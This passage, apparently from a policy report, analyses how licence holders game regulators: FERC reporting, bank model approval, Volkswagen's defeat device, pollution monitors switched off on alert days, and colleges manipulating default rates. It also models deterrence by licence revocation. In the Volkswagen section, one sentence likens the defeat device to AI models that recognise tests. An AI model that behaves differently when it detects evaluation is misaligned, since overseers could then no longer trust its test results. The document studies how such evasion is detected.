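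California objected that a report only has to arouse suspicion, since investigators can then find the proof. FERC accepted that standard but found that the reports would not have met it. FERC had never rejected a report for lumping sales together, and the grid operator's head of market monitoring testified that neither he nor his staff had known that the reports existed. In March 2022, FERC still listed a Ninth Circuit challenge to the order.

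The 2021 findings cover two sellers, one of which argued that it had less than 1 per cent of the market, so they do not show that the reports were useless in general. But they are hard to reconcile with FERC's 2004 defence, which justified market rates by pointing to reports that it later said lacked the details needed to reveal the main abuses. Anyone designing a reporting duty should first identify the abuse they want to catch, then require the data that would expose it and make sure that somebody reads the reports.

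The order also left the buyers to prove what the missing information would have revealed. This makes some sense when the remedy is a refund, because FERC must connect the violation to a price, but that reason does not apply to revocation. FERC revoked Enron's authority without calculating what a truthful report would have changed.

FERC has since begun to rely less on sellers alone. *Filing Process and Data Collection for the Electric Quarterly Report*, a rule FERC published in March 2026, requires regional grid operators to produce reports of their market participants' transactions and sellers to file their own reports in a standard machine-readable format.

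### FERC's rule on changes in status

Before 2005, a seller could be allowed to wait until its three-year review to report changes. FERC (2005) ended that option and added a reporting duty to every seller's tariff. Sellers then had 30 days to report a change until FERC switched to quarterly deadlines, according to FERC's *Notice of Change in Status*.

The current rule is section 35.42 of Title 18, reproduced in the eCFR's *Change in status reporting requirement*, part of the government's online code of regulations. It makes timely reporting a condition of both obtaining and keeping market-based rate authority. A seller must report any departure from the characteristics on which FERC relied, including:

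- a cumulative net increase of 100 megawatts or more in any one geographic market, whether the seller owns the capacity, controls it or buys its output under long-term firm contracts
- ownership or control of inputs to electricity production, or of transmission lines
- a new affiliation with a company that has any of these, or that has a franchised service area
- a new "ultimate upstream affiliate", meaning an owner at the top of the corporate chain

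A seller must report each quarter's changes by the end of the following month, so changes made between January and March are due by 30 April. It must also update its entry in FERC's database, which includes a list of its power stations, by the 15th of the month after any change to the information there. If a seller buys a large plant on 2 January, the plant should therefore appear in the database by 15 February, though the formal notice is not due until 30 April. A late notice violates the tariff.

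FERC discourages sellers from filing notices just in case. According to FERC's *When to File*, a seller need not report that it has sold a power station, and if it files without a triggering event, FERC will either ask it to withdraw the notice or treat the change as material. FERC estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that it receives 355 notices a year that require an updated list of assets, and that each takes about 49 hours and costs about $4,700. This burden is modest, so it is unlikely to explain why a seller would conceal a large acquisition.

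The 100-megawatt threshold has a weakness: it is a fixed amount, while FERC's market-share screen uses a percentage. In a market with 6,000 megawatts of uncommitted capacity, 99 megawatts is less than 2 per cent. In a market of 1,000 megawatts, a seller with 150 could gain control of another 99 already counted in the total and go from 15 to almost 25 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which FERC presumes market power. The rule's general wording would still require the seller to report, because the list of triggers is not exhaustive, but a seller looking only at the number might think otherwise. A threshold that accounted for market size would remove the doubt.

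"Control" is harder to quantify. The word is broad enough to cover Enron's profit-sharing partnerships, but the seller first judges whether a service contract has turned into control, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't.

### Approving changes in advance

European banks need their supervisors' permission before some changes to their risk models take effect. A large bank may use its own statistical models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and the results determine how much capital it must hold against losses. The calculation multiplies each loan by a risk weight, and the basic requirement is 8 per cent of the total. A bank that makes its model more optimistic therefore needs less capital, which tends to raise its profits.

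Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2014, a bank needed its supervisor's permission for any model change that cut the group's risk-weighted total for credit risk by at least 1.5 per cent, or the total for the loans the model covered by at least 15 per cent. Certain changes of method needed permission whatever their size. If a change needed no permission but cut the total for the loans the model covered by at least 5 per cent, the bank had to notify the supervisor two months beforehand. It could report most minor changes afterwards. The rules also forbade banks to split a material change into several smaller ones.

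Prior approval prevents a bank from profiting from a bad model before the supervisor has reviewed it. It also delays good changes, and the supervisor needs enough specialists to judge them. The delay is a particular problem for software that its maker expects to improve every few months.

The FDA has a third method for such products. The December 2022 legislation that reformed accelerated drug approval also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan for a device that uses AI, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, their likely benefits and risks, how it will develop and test them, and the results a new version must achieve before release. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new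 review if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

An invented example shows the differences. A power seller, a bank and a maker of software that flags strokes on brain scans each make one small change, one large change, and then a series of small changes that add up. The bank starts with €100 billion of risk-weighted loans, and the model it changes covers €12.5 billion of them.

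| Holder and rule | Small change | Large change | Small changes that add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seller, FERC's rule | Gains 60 megawatts: updates the database, files no notice | Gains 500 megawatts: files a notice after the quarter ends and keeps selling meanwhile | Gains another 60 in the same market: files a notice, because the total is now 120 |
| Bank, EU rules of 2014 | Cuts the total by €0.5 billion: reports it afterwards | Cuts the total by €2 billion: waits for permission | Makes four unrelated cuts of €0.5 billion: the size test applies to each separately |
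| Software maker, FDA plan | Retrains the software on more scans, as planned: tests, records and releases it | Adds the detection of tumours, which the plan does not cover: applies for a new review | Retrains it five times: releases each version that passes the planned tests |

FERC's rule deals best with accumulation because it adds the changes together. The EU's ban on splitting applies to a bank that divides a single change into smaller ones, but it is less effective against honest changes that all happen to have effects in the same direction. In the example, the four small cuts together save the bank as much capital as the single large one, €160 million at 8 per cent.

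How well an FDA plan handles a series of small declines depends on the baseline for its tests. Suppose the original software catches 95 per cent of strokes and the plan allows each version to do up to one percentage point worse than the version before. After five updates the software could be down to 90 per cent without failing a test. If the plan instead requires every version to catch at least 94 per cent, a version with a second one-point drop would fail and could not be released. The same drift could affect an AI agent whose developer updates it often.

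An advance plan works only for changes that somebody can foresee and test. FERC could hardly approve a range of future takeovers, since the effect of each would depend on what rival sellers owned at the time. Prior approval also can't help with a change that the holder conceals. All three methods rely on the holder to recognize and report changes, so the holder needs a reason to do so.

### Why a reported violation must cost less

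Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when people have a reason to report their own harmful acts. The authorities inspect people with probability *p* and impose a sanction *s* on anyone they find to have committed a harmful act. Anyone who confesses receives a smaller sanction *r* for certain and escapes inspection. People who care only about the average outcome will confess if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

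Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected, and the fine for a violation found by inspection is $1 million. If the company conceals a violation, it expects to lose 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000. If the fine for a reported violation is $300,000, the company will stay silent, even though reporting would cost it $700,000 less than being caught. If that fine is $100,000 or just below, it will report.

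The discount need not encourage more violations. With *r* at $100,000, a company breaks the rule only if it expects to gain more than $100,000, as it would if confession were impossible. If 200 of the 1,000 companies break the rule and confess, inspectors visit a tenth of the other 800, making 80 visits instead of 100. At $5,000 a visit, this saves the authorities $100,000. A fine of $20,000 for reported violations would also bring confessions, but companies that stood to gain between $20,000 and $100,000 would then profit from breaking the rule.

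Kaplow and Shavell's result depends on the regulator continuing to inspect everybody who does not confess. If *p* falls to zero, nobody will pay anything to confess. Cautious companies may be willing to pay somewhat more than *p* × *s*, because a known payment spares them the risk of a ruinous one.

The threat of revocation gives sellers a reason to conceal changes they are required to report. Suppose a seller's authority is worth $20 million to it and FERC has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a concealed change. Concealment then has an expected cost of $2 million. If FERC revoked the authority of every seller that reported too large a market share, reporting would cost $20 million, and no seller acting on these figures would report. The loss of authority discourages honest reporting as effectively as a fine would, even though the seller may have done nothing wrong by growing.

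FERC's procedure allows a cheaper outcome, because a seller that fails a screen can submit a fuller study, take steps to reduce its market power or accept cost-based rates. The refunds that the Ninth Circuit recognized in *Lockyer* make concealment more expensive. If the seller in the example also had to repay $30 million on discovery, its expected cost of hiding the change would rise to 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, and it would do better to report the change whenever FERC's response would cost it less than that. After the 2021 order, though, a seller may doubt that FERC would ever order the refund.

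### What companies disclose in practice

Since 1995, under the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence if it finds the violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The company must find the violation before an inspector does. The EPA can still take away any money the company saved by breaking the law.

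Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern a failure to report something. They therefore questioned the EPA's claim that the policy's record proved its success.

The pattern may be innocent, since internal audits may be better at finding missing forms than faulty equipment. It would also follow from Kaplow and Shavell's condition if serious violations carry costs that the EPA does not waive. A company that admits to a leak may face a large repair bill and lawsuits from its neighbours, so a reduced fine may not bring the cost of confessing below the expected cost of silence. The most direct test of the theory would be whether more inspections lead to more disclosures, and researchers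 disagree about whether they do.

A second line of research examines whether companies behave better after reporting their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took voluntary disclosure as a sign that a company was policing itself well and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was warranted.

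In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that committed to self-policing. But when they divided the facilities by past record, they found strong evidence of this effect at those with clean records and none at those with more problematic ones. Companies also choose whether to disclose, so those that come forward may already have been improving for other reasons.

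This is a reason for a regulator that can revoke an authority to separate two rewards that the EPA combined, lower sanctions for reported violations and fewer inspections afterwards. The lower sanction is necessary because a holder will not report a violation without it. But if reporting also reduced inspections, a holder with a poor record could admit to some late paperwork to hide something worse. Partial disclosure is a danger in safety cases too, as when the driverless-car company Cruise gave Californian regulators an incomplete account of a crash in 2023. A regulator can reduce the fine for what a holder discloses and keep inspecting for what it leaves out, at least until the holder has a clean record that somebody else has checked.

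## How gaming is detected, and how monitoring is itself gamed

A regulator needs evidence from outside a holder's reports to find what they leave out. It can measure a product in ordinary use, make surprise checks, choose the auditor itself, or compare the holder's forecasts with what later happened. Regulators and researchers have uncovered serious gaming with each of these methods, and holders have found ways around most of them.

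### Laboratory tests and ordinary driving

EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* describes two bans in the US Clean Air Act. Nobody may sell a new car without a valid certificate of conformity, and nobody may make, sell or install a defeat device, which is a part or program that bypasses the required emission controls. To get a certificate, the manufacturer describes the car in an application and submits laboratory results. The certificate covers only cars that match that description in all material respects. The EPA approves hundreds of thousands of cars based on tests of a few, which makes sense only if the rest are built and programmed the same way. The EPA has therefore not approved a car that runs undisclosed software on the road, even if an identical car passed the test.

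Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that could detect a laboratory emissions test. In such a test the car sits on rollers while a technician follows a set pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software checked for a strict combination of signs, including steering angle and barometric pressure, according to The Truth About Cars' *TFLCar's Jetta Dyno Test Doesn't Show Us "Test Mode"* (2015). The car ran its emission controls fully when the signs matched and cut them back in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage health, at up to 40 times the legal limit with 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times with 3.0-litre engines.

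Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions, because the cars passed it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments on cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess appeared in older cars with one type of exhaust treatment and newer cars with another. That made a single faulty component an unlikely explanation.

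The high emissions measured on the road raised suspicion but did not prove cheating, since hills, cold weather and hard acceleration also raise emissions. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and found little improvement. The EPA and California then made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the readings. In September 2015, needing those certificates, the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during certification tests.

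Volkswagen's September admission was incomplete. In November the EPA accused the company of using a similar device in 3.0-litre cars from 2014 onwards, and Volkswagen officials then told the agency that the device had been in every such model sold in the United States since 2009. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees kept deleting computer files after the admission. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

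Comparing a product's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use works best when the difference is large. If traffic and weather can double an honest car's emissions from one trip to the next, a few trips won't reveal cheating that raises emissions by 20 per cent, but they will reveal cheating that raises them by a factor of 40. The investigator must also know which mode the product is in. When the car-review channel TFLCar ran a Jetta on rollers after the scandal broke, dashboard warnings appeared and the technician assumed that the car had entered its test mode. The Truth About Cars thought this very unlikely, because the required conditions would be hard to reproduce in such a setting. Investigators face the same difficulty with AI models that recognize tests.

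Within a week of its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. Screening makes a defeat device harder to design if the agency varies the tests, because a manufacturer that learns a new test can write software to recognize it too.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Polluters can game monitoring without software if the regulator publishes the dates of its checks. Under the Clean Air Act, many US monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Using satellite readings, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that particle pollution in areas with these monitors was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Neither weather nor weekend traffic can explain the gap, because weather does not follow a six-day cycle and the monitored days rotate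 through the week.

The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. In a warning, a city can ask people to drive less and factories to postpone some work. Because the air was actually cleaner on monitored days, an inspector who checked the instruments would have found nothing wrong with them.

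A difference of 1.6 per cent matters to a county close to the limit, though it is trivial for most places. If the limit is an average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre, the true average is 12.1, and monitored days are 1.6 per cent cleaner than the rest, the monitor will record an average of about 11.9 and the county will pass. Some places also had much larger gaps than others. The American Economic Association, which published the study, reported that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have high particle levels and one-in-six-day monitoring, and that wood-product manufacturing and mining were common there. A regulator can use this pattern to decide where to investigate, but cannot identify from it which factory changed its timetable.

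Monitoring every day, or on secret random days, would remove the advantage of knowing the monitoring schedule, but it would not help if the body that risks a penalty also controls the instrument. In the United States, state and local agencies run most monitors, and their areas face costly restrictions if the readings are too high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors went offline more often when local governments issued public alerts forecasting bad air. They first found that a Jersey City monitor already under suspicion took about a third fewer samples on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

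Some of these shutdowns may have innocent causes, since the heat that worsens pollution can also break equipment. A regulator can remove the incentive to switch off monitors without knowing which shutdowns were deliberate. It can fill in the missing days with estimates from satellites or neighbouring monitors, two remedies that Mu and colleagues assessed, so that a shutdown no longer keeps a high-pollution day out of the record.

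### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Many regulators rely on private auditors. This saves public money, but the audited company often chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by reporting violations. The Indian state of Gujarat used this arrangement for factories with high pollution potential. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative there in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

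They divided the plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

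Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal standard. Duflo and colleagues say that auditors found only 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent were. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how widely emissions varied between plants.

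The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of places that happen to have different auditing rules. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors independently might achieve little on its own if they could still submit invented numbers without anyone repeating the measurements.

A company or city can also reward an examiner it did not choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studied China, where outside firms operate the air-quality stations in cities assigned to them. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics, and firms did not run stations in their home cities. City governments nevertheless gave other contracts to the firms that ran their monitors, and measured air pollution dropped around the time they signed them. After a reform of the monitoring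 system, younger officials increased these purchases, but officials too old for promotion did not, which makes it less likely that the cities just happened to be cleaning up their air at the time. Regulators should forbid other business between the examiner and the examined, as well as control who assigns and pays for the audit.

### Banks' forecasts and their losses

Some holders make predictions that the regulator can later compare with what happened. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital need permission to use or change them. For trading, the model produces a daily "value at risk", a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank puts its 99 per cent value at risk at €10 million, it expects to lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an "exception", and supervisors count exceptions in a procedure called backtesting.

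Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99 per cent forecast should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. An honest bank may have five through bad luck, and a bank that understates its risk may have two. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, gives the odds of each count in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, assuming that each day is independent of the others. It uses these odds to sort banks into three zones. The table compares an accurate model with one whose forecast covers only 97 per cent of days.

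| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance with an accurate model | Chance with a 97 per cent model | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 89.2% | 12.8% | Normally nothing |
| 5 to 9 (amber) | 10.8% | 65.1% | Raises the bank's capital requirement |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 22.1% | Raises it further, or withdraws the model |

Suppose a supervisor oversees 1,000 banks, of which 900 have accurate models and 100 have models that cover only 97 per cent of days. An accurate model produces exactly seven exceptions in 1.0 per cent of years, and a 97 per cent model does so in 14.9 per cent. In one year, about nine of the accurate models and 15 of the faulty ones will have seven exceptions. A bank with seven exceptions is more likely than not to have a faulty model, but a supervisor who withdrew permission from all 24 banks would be wrong about nine of them. No single cut-off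 avoids both penalising accurate models and missing faulty ones, so the committee raises capital requirements in steps before it considers withdrawal.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also applies a stricter consequence to individual trading desks, the teams that trade particular products. Under its *Internal models approach* (version effective from January 2023), a desk loses the use of its model if, in the latest 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99 per cent forecast or more than 30 to its 97.5 per cent forecast. It must then calculate its capital with a standard formula. Accurate forecasts would produce an average of 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions, respectively.

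These thresholds protect honest desks, but they are lenient. By the committee's calculations, a desk whose 99 per cent forecast really covers 97 per cent of days would stay within the limit of 12 exceptions in 96 per cent of years. A desk with 95 per cent coverage, which has five times as many exceptions as it should, would still stay within the limit in slightly more than half of years.

The desk must also pass a second test, which checks whether its risk model captures what drives its profits. Each day the bank calculates the change in the value of the desk's positions twice, once with the risk model and once with the system it uses to price its trades. It then compares 250 days of results. The desk loses permission to use its model if the correlation between the two rankings of days falls below 0.70, or if the distributions of gains and losses differ too much. This can expose a model that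 omits an important risk before that risk causes a large loss. To regain permission, the desk must reach the green zone on this test and meet the limits on exceptions over the previous 12 months.

Two other rules prevent simple forms of gaming. If the bank fails to produce a day's profit figure or forecast, the day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing from gaps like those Mu and colleagues found in pollution data. The bank must also calculate both its actual losses and the losses it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count of exceptions applies, so fees and trades made during the day cannot hide a loss that the model should have predicted.

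### Evidence that banks understated their risk

Backtesting is also weak because a bank that understates its risk saves capital at once but faces any penalty later. If markets stay calm, it may never face one. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) asked whether banks understated their risk more when capital was scarce. They collected 497 quarterly observations of forecasts and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013.

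A 99 per cent forecast should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and these banks averaged 0.54. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09, so a supervisor who looked only at those years would have thought the models too cautious. The average rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and fell to 0.15 afterwards.

The crisis surprised everybody, so the rise doesn't show that any bank cheated. The researchers therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital (shareholders' money as a share of assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Taking more risk should not cause more exceptions, because the bank should also forecast larger losses. On further assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimated that such a bank understated its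 risk by about 20 per cent, which reduced the capital it had to hold against trading losses by a fifth.

If daily losses follow a bell curve, a forecast that is 20 per cent too low covers about 97 per cent of days. Backtesting would then probably put a bank that did this in the amber zone, as the table shows, with less than a one-in-four chance of the red zone. If markets were calmer than usual, the bank might stay in the green zone.

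The researchers also looked at how banks behaved around the boundary between the green and amber zones (amber was then called yellow). A bank with few recent exceptions has a reason to forecast cautiously, since one or two more could bring extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge, while a bank already over the boundary has less to lose from another exception. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those with between four and eight averaged 2.38.

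This comparison is weaker than the one based on capital. Only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, and a bank with many recent exceptions may have a bad model that keeps failing. Begley and colleagues replied that model quality should change gradually with the number of exceptions, not jump at the boundary. With so few cases, it is hard to tell a jump from a steep slope. They did not run the same test at the boundary of the red zone, where a bank risks losing permission to use its model, because they had few observations and banks there have conflicting incentives.

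The connection with capital is more persuasive, and it grew stronger under stress. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, capital one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Supervisors had the least reliable forecasts when they most needed to know which banks were in danger, and backtesting could confirm this only after the losses had occurred.

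### How US colleges gamed a revocation trigger

When a regulator ties revocation to a published number, the regulated party can manipulate that number. US colleges depend heavily on federal student aid, and the Department of Education can end a college's access to it if too many former students default on their loans. A college generally loses access to federal loans if its default rate exceeds 40 per cent in one year. It loses access to both loans and Pell Grants, which go to poorer students, if the rate is 30 per cent or more for three years running.

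A college's student loan default rate is the share of borrowers entering repayment in a given fiscal year who default within the three-year measurement period. A borrower counts as in default after 360 days without a required payment. Borrowers can ask for forbearance, which postpones payments while interest builds up. The formula treats borrowers in forbearance as repaying, even though they may pay nothing. Someone who spends the first 25 months in forbearance and never makes a payment cannot default until the fourth year, when the default no longer counts against the college.

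A hypothetical college has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 320 would default within three years, a rate of 32 per cent. If the college persuades 400 borrowers to take long forbearances, including 100 of the 320, only 220 default in time to count, and the rate falls to 22 per cent. The other 100 never appear in a later year's figures, because each borrower counts only towards the figures for the year when repayment begins.

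The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the practice in *Federal Student Loans* (2018). GAO examined nine consultants that colleges had hired to keep their default rates down. The nine served about 1,300 schools, and five of them had encouraged forbearance when other options might have suited borrowers better. Some borrowers, for instance, could have had payments linked to their income and paid nothing while they earned little. Four consultants sent borrowers unrequested letters or emails containing only a forbearance application. One told them, wrongly, that default could cost them their food benefits, and another offered gift cards until 2013.

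The consultants' contracts closely followed the formula. Four consultants were paid by the number of overdue borrowers they brought up to date during the three years, and eight had no clients that paid them to contact overdue borrowers afterwards. Forbearance was also quicker to arrange than an income-based plan, because borrowers could get it by telephone without documents. One college president told GAO that he did not mind whether his consultant encouraged forbearance, as long as borrowers did not default within the three years and the consultant followed federal rules. Nearly 90 per cent of that college's borrowers spent time in forbearance.

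Forbearance improved the colleges' figures but cost borrowers extra interest. GAO calculated that somebody who owed $30,000 and spent all three years in forbearance would pay an extra $6,742. For many borrowers, forbearance also delayed default without preventing it. Among those who began repayment in fiscal year 2013 and spent at least 18 months in forbearance, 1.7 per cent defaulted within three years, but 9.4 per cent did so in the fourth year alone.

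The share of borrowers with such long forbearances doubled from 10 to 20 per cent between the 2009 and 2013 groups. Colleges did not cause all of that increase, because the recession had left many people unable to pay. GAO's findings about the nine consultants also cannot be generalized to the whole industry because of how it selected them. The pattern was more suspicious at the 364 schools whose default rates had fallen by ten percentage points or more, where the share of borrowers in long forbearance doubled while the share paying down their debt halved. If those schools had really helped their former students to repay, the share paying down their debt should have risen.

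GAO then recalculated the default rates without borrowers who had spent 18 months or more in forbearance and had not defaulted in the period. Only 35 schools had official rates of 30 per cent or more. The recalculation added 265, of which 261 had received a combined $2.7 billion in federal loans and Pell Grants in one academic year. Not all of the added schools were gaming the rule, and not all would have lost their aid, since that generally takes three years at that level. The recalculation can also overstate the default rate. At the invented college, it gives 220 defaults among 600 borrowers, or 37 per cent, when the true figure is 32 per cent. GAO acknowledged that nobody can know how many borrowers would have defaulted without forbearance.

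By then, the official trigger rarely led to sanctions. In fiscal year 1994, 1,028 schools were subject to sanctions for high default rates, compared with only ten in 2017. The decline was partly a success, since many of the worst schools had lost their aid and closed. But of the ten schools the department listed in 2016, eight appealed successfully and only two lost their eligibility. Those two accounted for 67 of the nearly 590,000 borrowers whose defaults were counted.

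Encouraging forbearance was often legal. The department told GAO that it had no explicit authority to require colleges or their consultants to give accurate and complete advice to students who had left. GAO suggested that Congress require such advice. It also suggested that Congress either change how the formula treats long forbearance or add a second measure, such as the share of borrowers who have paid off some of what they originally borrowed. A college cannot improve that share by postponing payments. But borrowers on income-based plans may pay too little to reduce their debt, and the measure would count them as failures even if they kept to their agreements. The department could also follow a random sample of borrowers into later years, so that a college would not know whose default might still count.

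In 1999, GAO first proposed leaving postponed loans out of the calculation. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills to change the formula, but GAO reports that none had become law as of February 2026.

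## When the threat of revocation deters gaming

Better monitoring makes a regulator more likely to catch a licence holder gaming the rules. Whether this deters the holder also depends on how much the holder gains from gaming, how much the licence is worth and whether the regulator would actually revoke it.

### The basic condition

Suppose a licence holder earns a profit of π in each period and could add *g* in any period by gaming the rules. Each time it games, the regulator catches it with probability *q*. If caught, it loses the licence from the next period on. The holder values a payment next period at δ times the same payment today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

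A holder that is always honest can expect profits worth

π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

A holder that always games earns π + *g* now. With probability 1 − *q* it keeps its licence and faces the same prospects next period. The value of gaming, *V*, therefore satisfies *V* = π + *g* + δ(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives

*V* = (π + *g*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)).

Honesty pays at least as well when π/(1 − δ) is no smaller than *V*. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

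*g* ≤ δ*q*π/(1 − δ).

The licence value, δπ/(1 − δ), is the present value of the future profit that revocation would take away. The holder stays honest if one period's gain from gaming is no more than the licence value multiplied by the chance of losing the licence.

With π = 10 and δ = 0.9, an honest holder's profits are worth 100, with 10 coming from this period and 90 from later periods. If *q* = 0.1, the threat of revocation deters gaming that raises profits by no more than 0.1 × 90 = 9 a period. If gaming adds exactly 9, the holder's profits are worth 19/0.19 = 100, the same as if it were honest.

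Suppose the regulator still catches gaming one time in ten but revokes the licence in only one of every five cases it detects, and lets the others go unpunished. The effective *q* falls to 0.02 and the limit to 1.8. Gaming that adds 5 a period, which would have lowered the value of the business before, now raises it from 100 to about 127.

### What the regulator can change

The probability *q* is the chance of detecting gaming multiplied by the chance of acting on it, so doubling either doubles *q*. A regulator that buys better instruments but is reluctant to act on the results wastes much of the money. But *q* should be high only for holders that game. If the regulator also revokes honest holders' licences by mistake, honesty is worth less and gaming adds less to the risk of revocation.

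The table changes one assumption at a time in the example.

| Change to the example | Largest gain per period that the threat deters |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Only one detection in five leads to revocation | 1.8 |
| The regulator wrongly revokes an honest holder's licence in 2 per cent of periods | 6.1 |
| The holder could still earn 7 a period without the licence | 2.7 |
| The holder is less patient, with δ = 0.8 | 4 |
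| The holder has an even chance of failing before next period anyway | 4.5 |
| The owner, once caught, can sell the business for 80 per cent of the licence value | 1.8 |

Only profit that depends on the licence counts towards π, so a utility has less to fear from losing market-based rates than a pure trading company does. A regulator can make each licence more valuable by issuing fewer licences, but customers then pay more because there is less competition, and each holder becomes harder to replace.

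The discount factor depends on interest rates and on how long the decision-maker expects to benefit from the licence. A manager who will leave next year with a bonus based on this year's profit may care little about a licence that would serve the company for decades. Revocation mainly hurts shareholders, so a regulator may also need sanctions against individuals.

The gain from gaming also varies. A threat that deters gains of up to 9 will fail in a summer when shortages raise the gain to 30, much as California's shortages raised it for some sellers in 2000. Making holders repay all their gains when caught adds little deterrence if detection is unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a holder still expects to keep nine-tenths of its gain, so repayment raises the largest gain the threat can deter only from 9 to 10. Changing the rule that makes gaming profitable is usually a better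 way to reduce *g*.

### Holders with little to lose

The threat is weakest when a holder is close to bankruptcy, as Enron was in late 2001. A 50 per cent chance of failure halves the limit in the example, and a 90 per cent chance cuts it to 0.9. If a company can survive only by gaming the rules, revocation would leave it no worse off than following them.

Fines have a similar weakness, because a company cannot pay more than it has. On 28 October 2026 an Australian court fined the casino company Star Entertainment Group A$260 million for breaking money-laundering laws. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches*, the government's financial intelligence agency had asked for A$400 million, while Star argued that anything above A$100 million would force it into liquidation. The judge gave it 19 months to pay in four instalments. Xinhua's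 *Australian casino giant hit with 183 million USD fine for money laundering* (2026) reports that Star's shares had fallen from A$3.80 in September 2021 to A$0.13, and that an American-led rescue had saved it from administration in April 2025.

The Star case shows how hard it is to punish a company once it is financially weak. The offences came before Star's financial troubles, so the case is not evidence that distress caused them. A regulator can act earlier by requiring licence holders to keep a minimum amount of capital and reviewing the licence of any that fall short. Penalties on individuals also still apply if the company collapses. A court fined Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, A$700,000 in June 2026 for not telling the board about suspicious conduct by an operator that brought gamblers to the casino.

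A healthy company may also have little to lose if its licence is worth little. With π = 1 instead of 10, the limit falls to 0.9. The same happens if the owners can set up a new company and get a new licence a month after losing the old one. A regulator can bar the owners as well as the company, or require a deposit that the holder forfeits on revocation. In the example with π = 1, a deposit whose loss would cost the holder 81 in today's money raises the limit back to 9.

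### Crown Melbourne, a holder too important to close

A holder with a very valuable licence may still doubt that the regulator would ever revoke it. Crown Melbourne runs the only licensed casino in the Australian state of Victoria. In 1983, before Victoria had a casino, the lawyer Xavier Connor advised the state to include a power to cancel licences in any casino law. But he worried that the power would be less effective than it seemed, because witnesses had warned that cancelling a licence would harm tourism, jobs and the state's economy.

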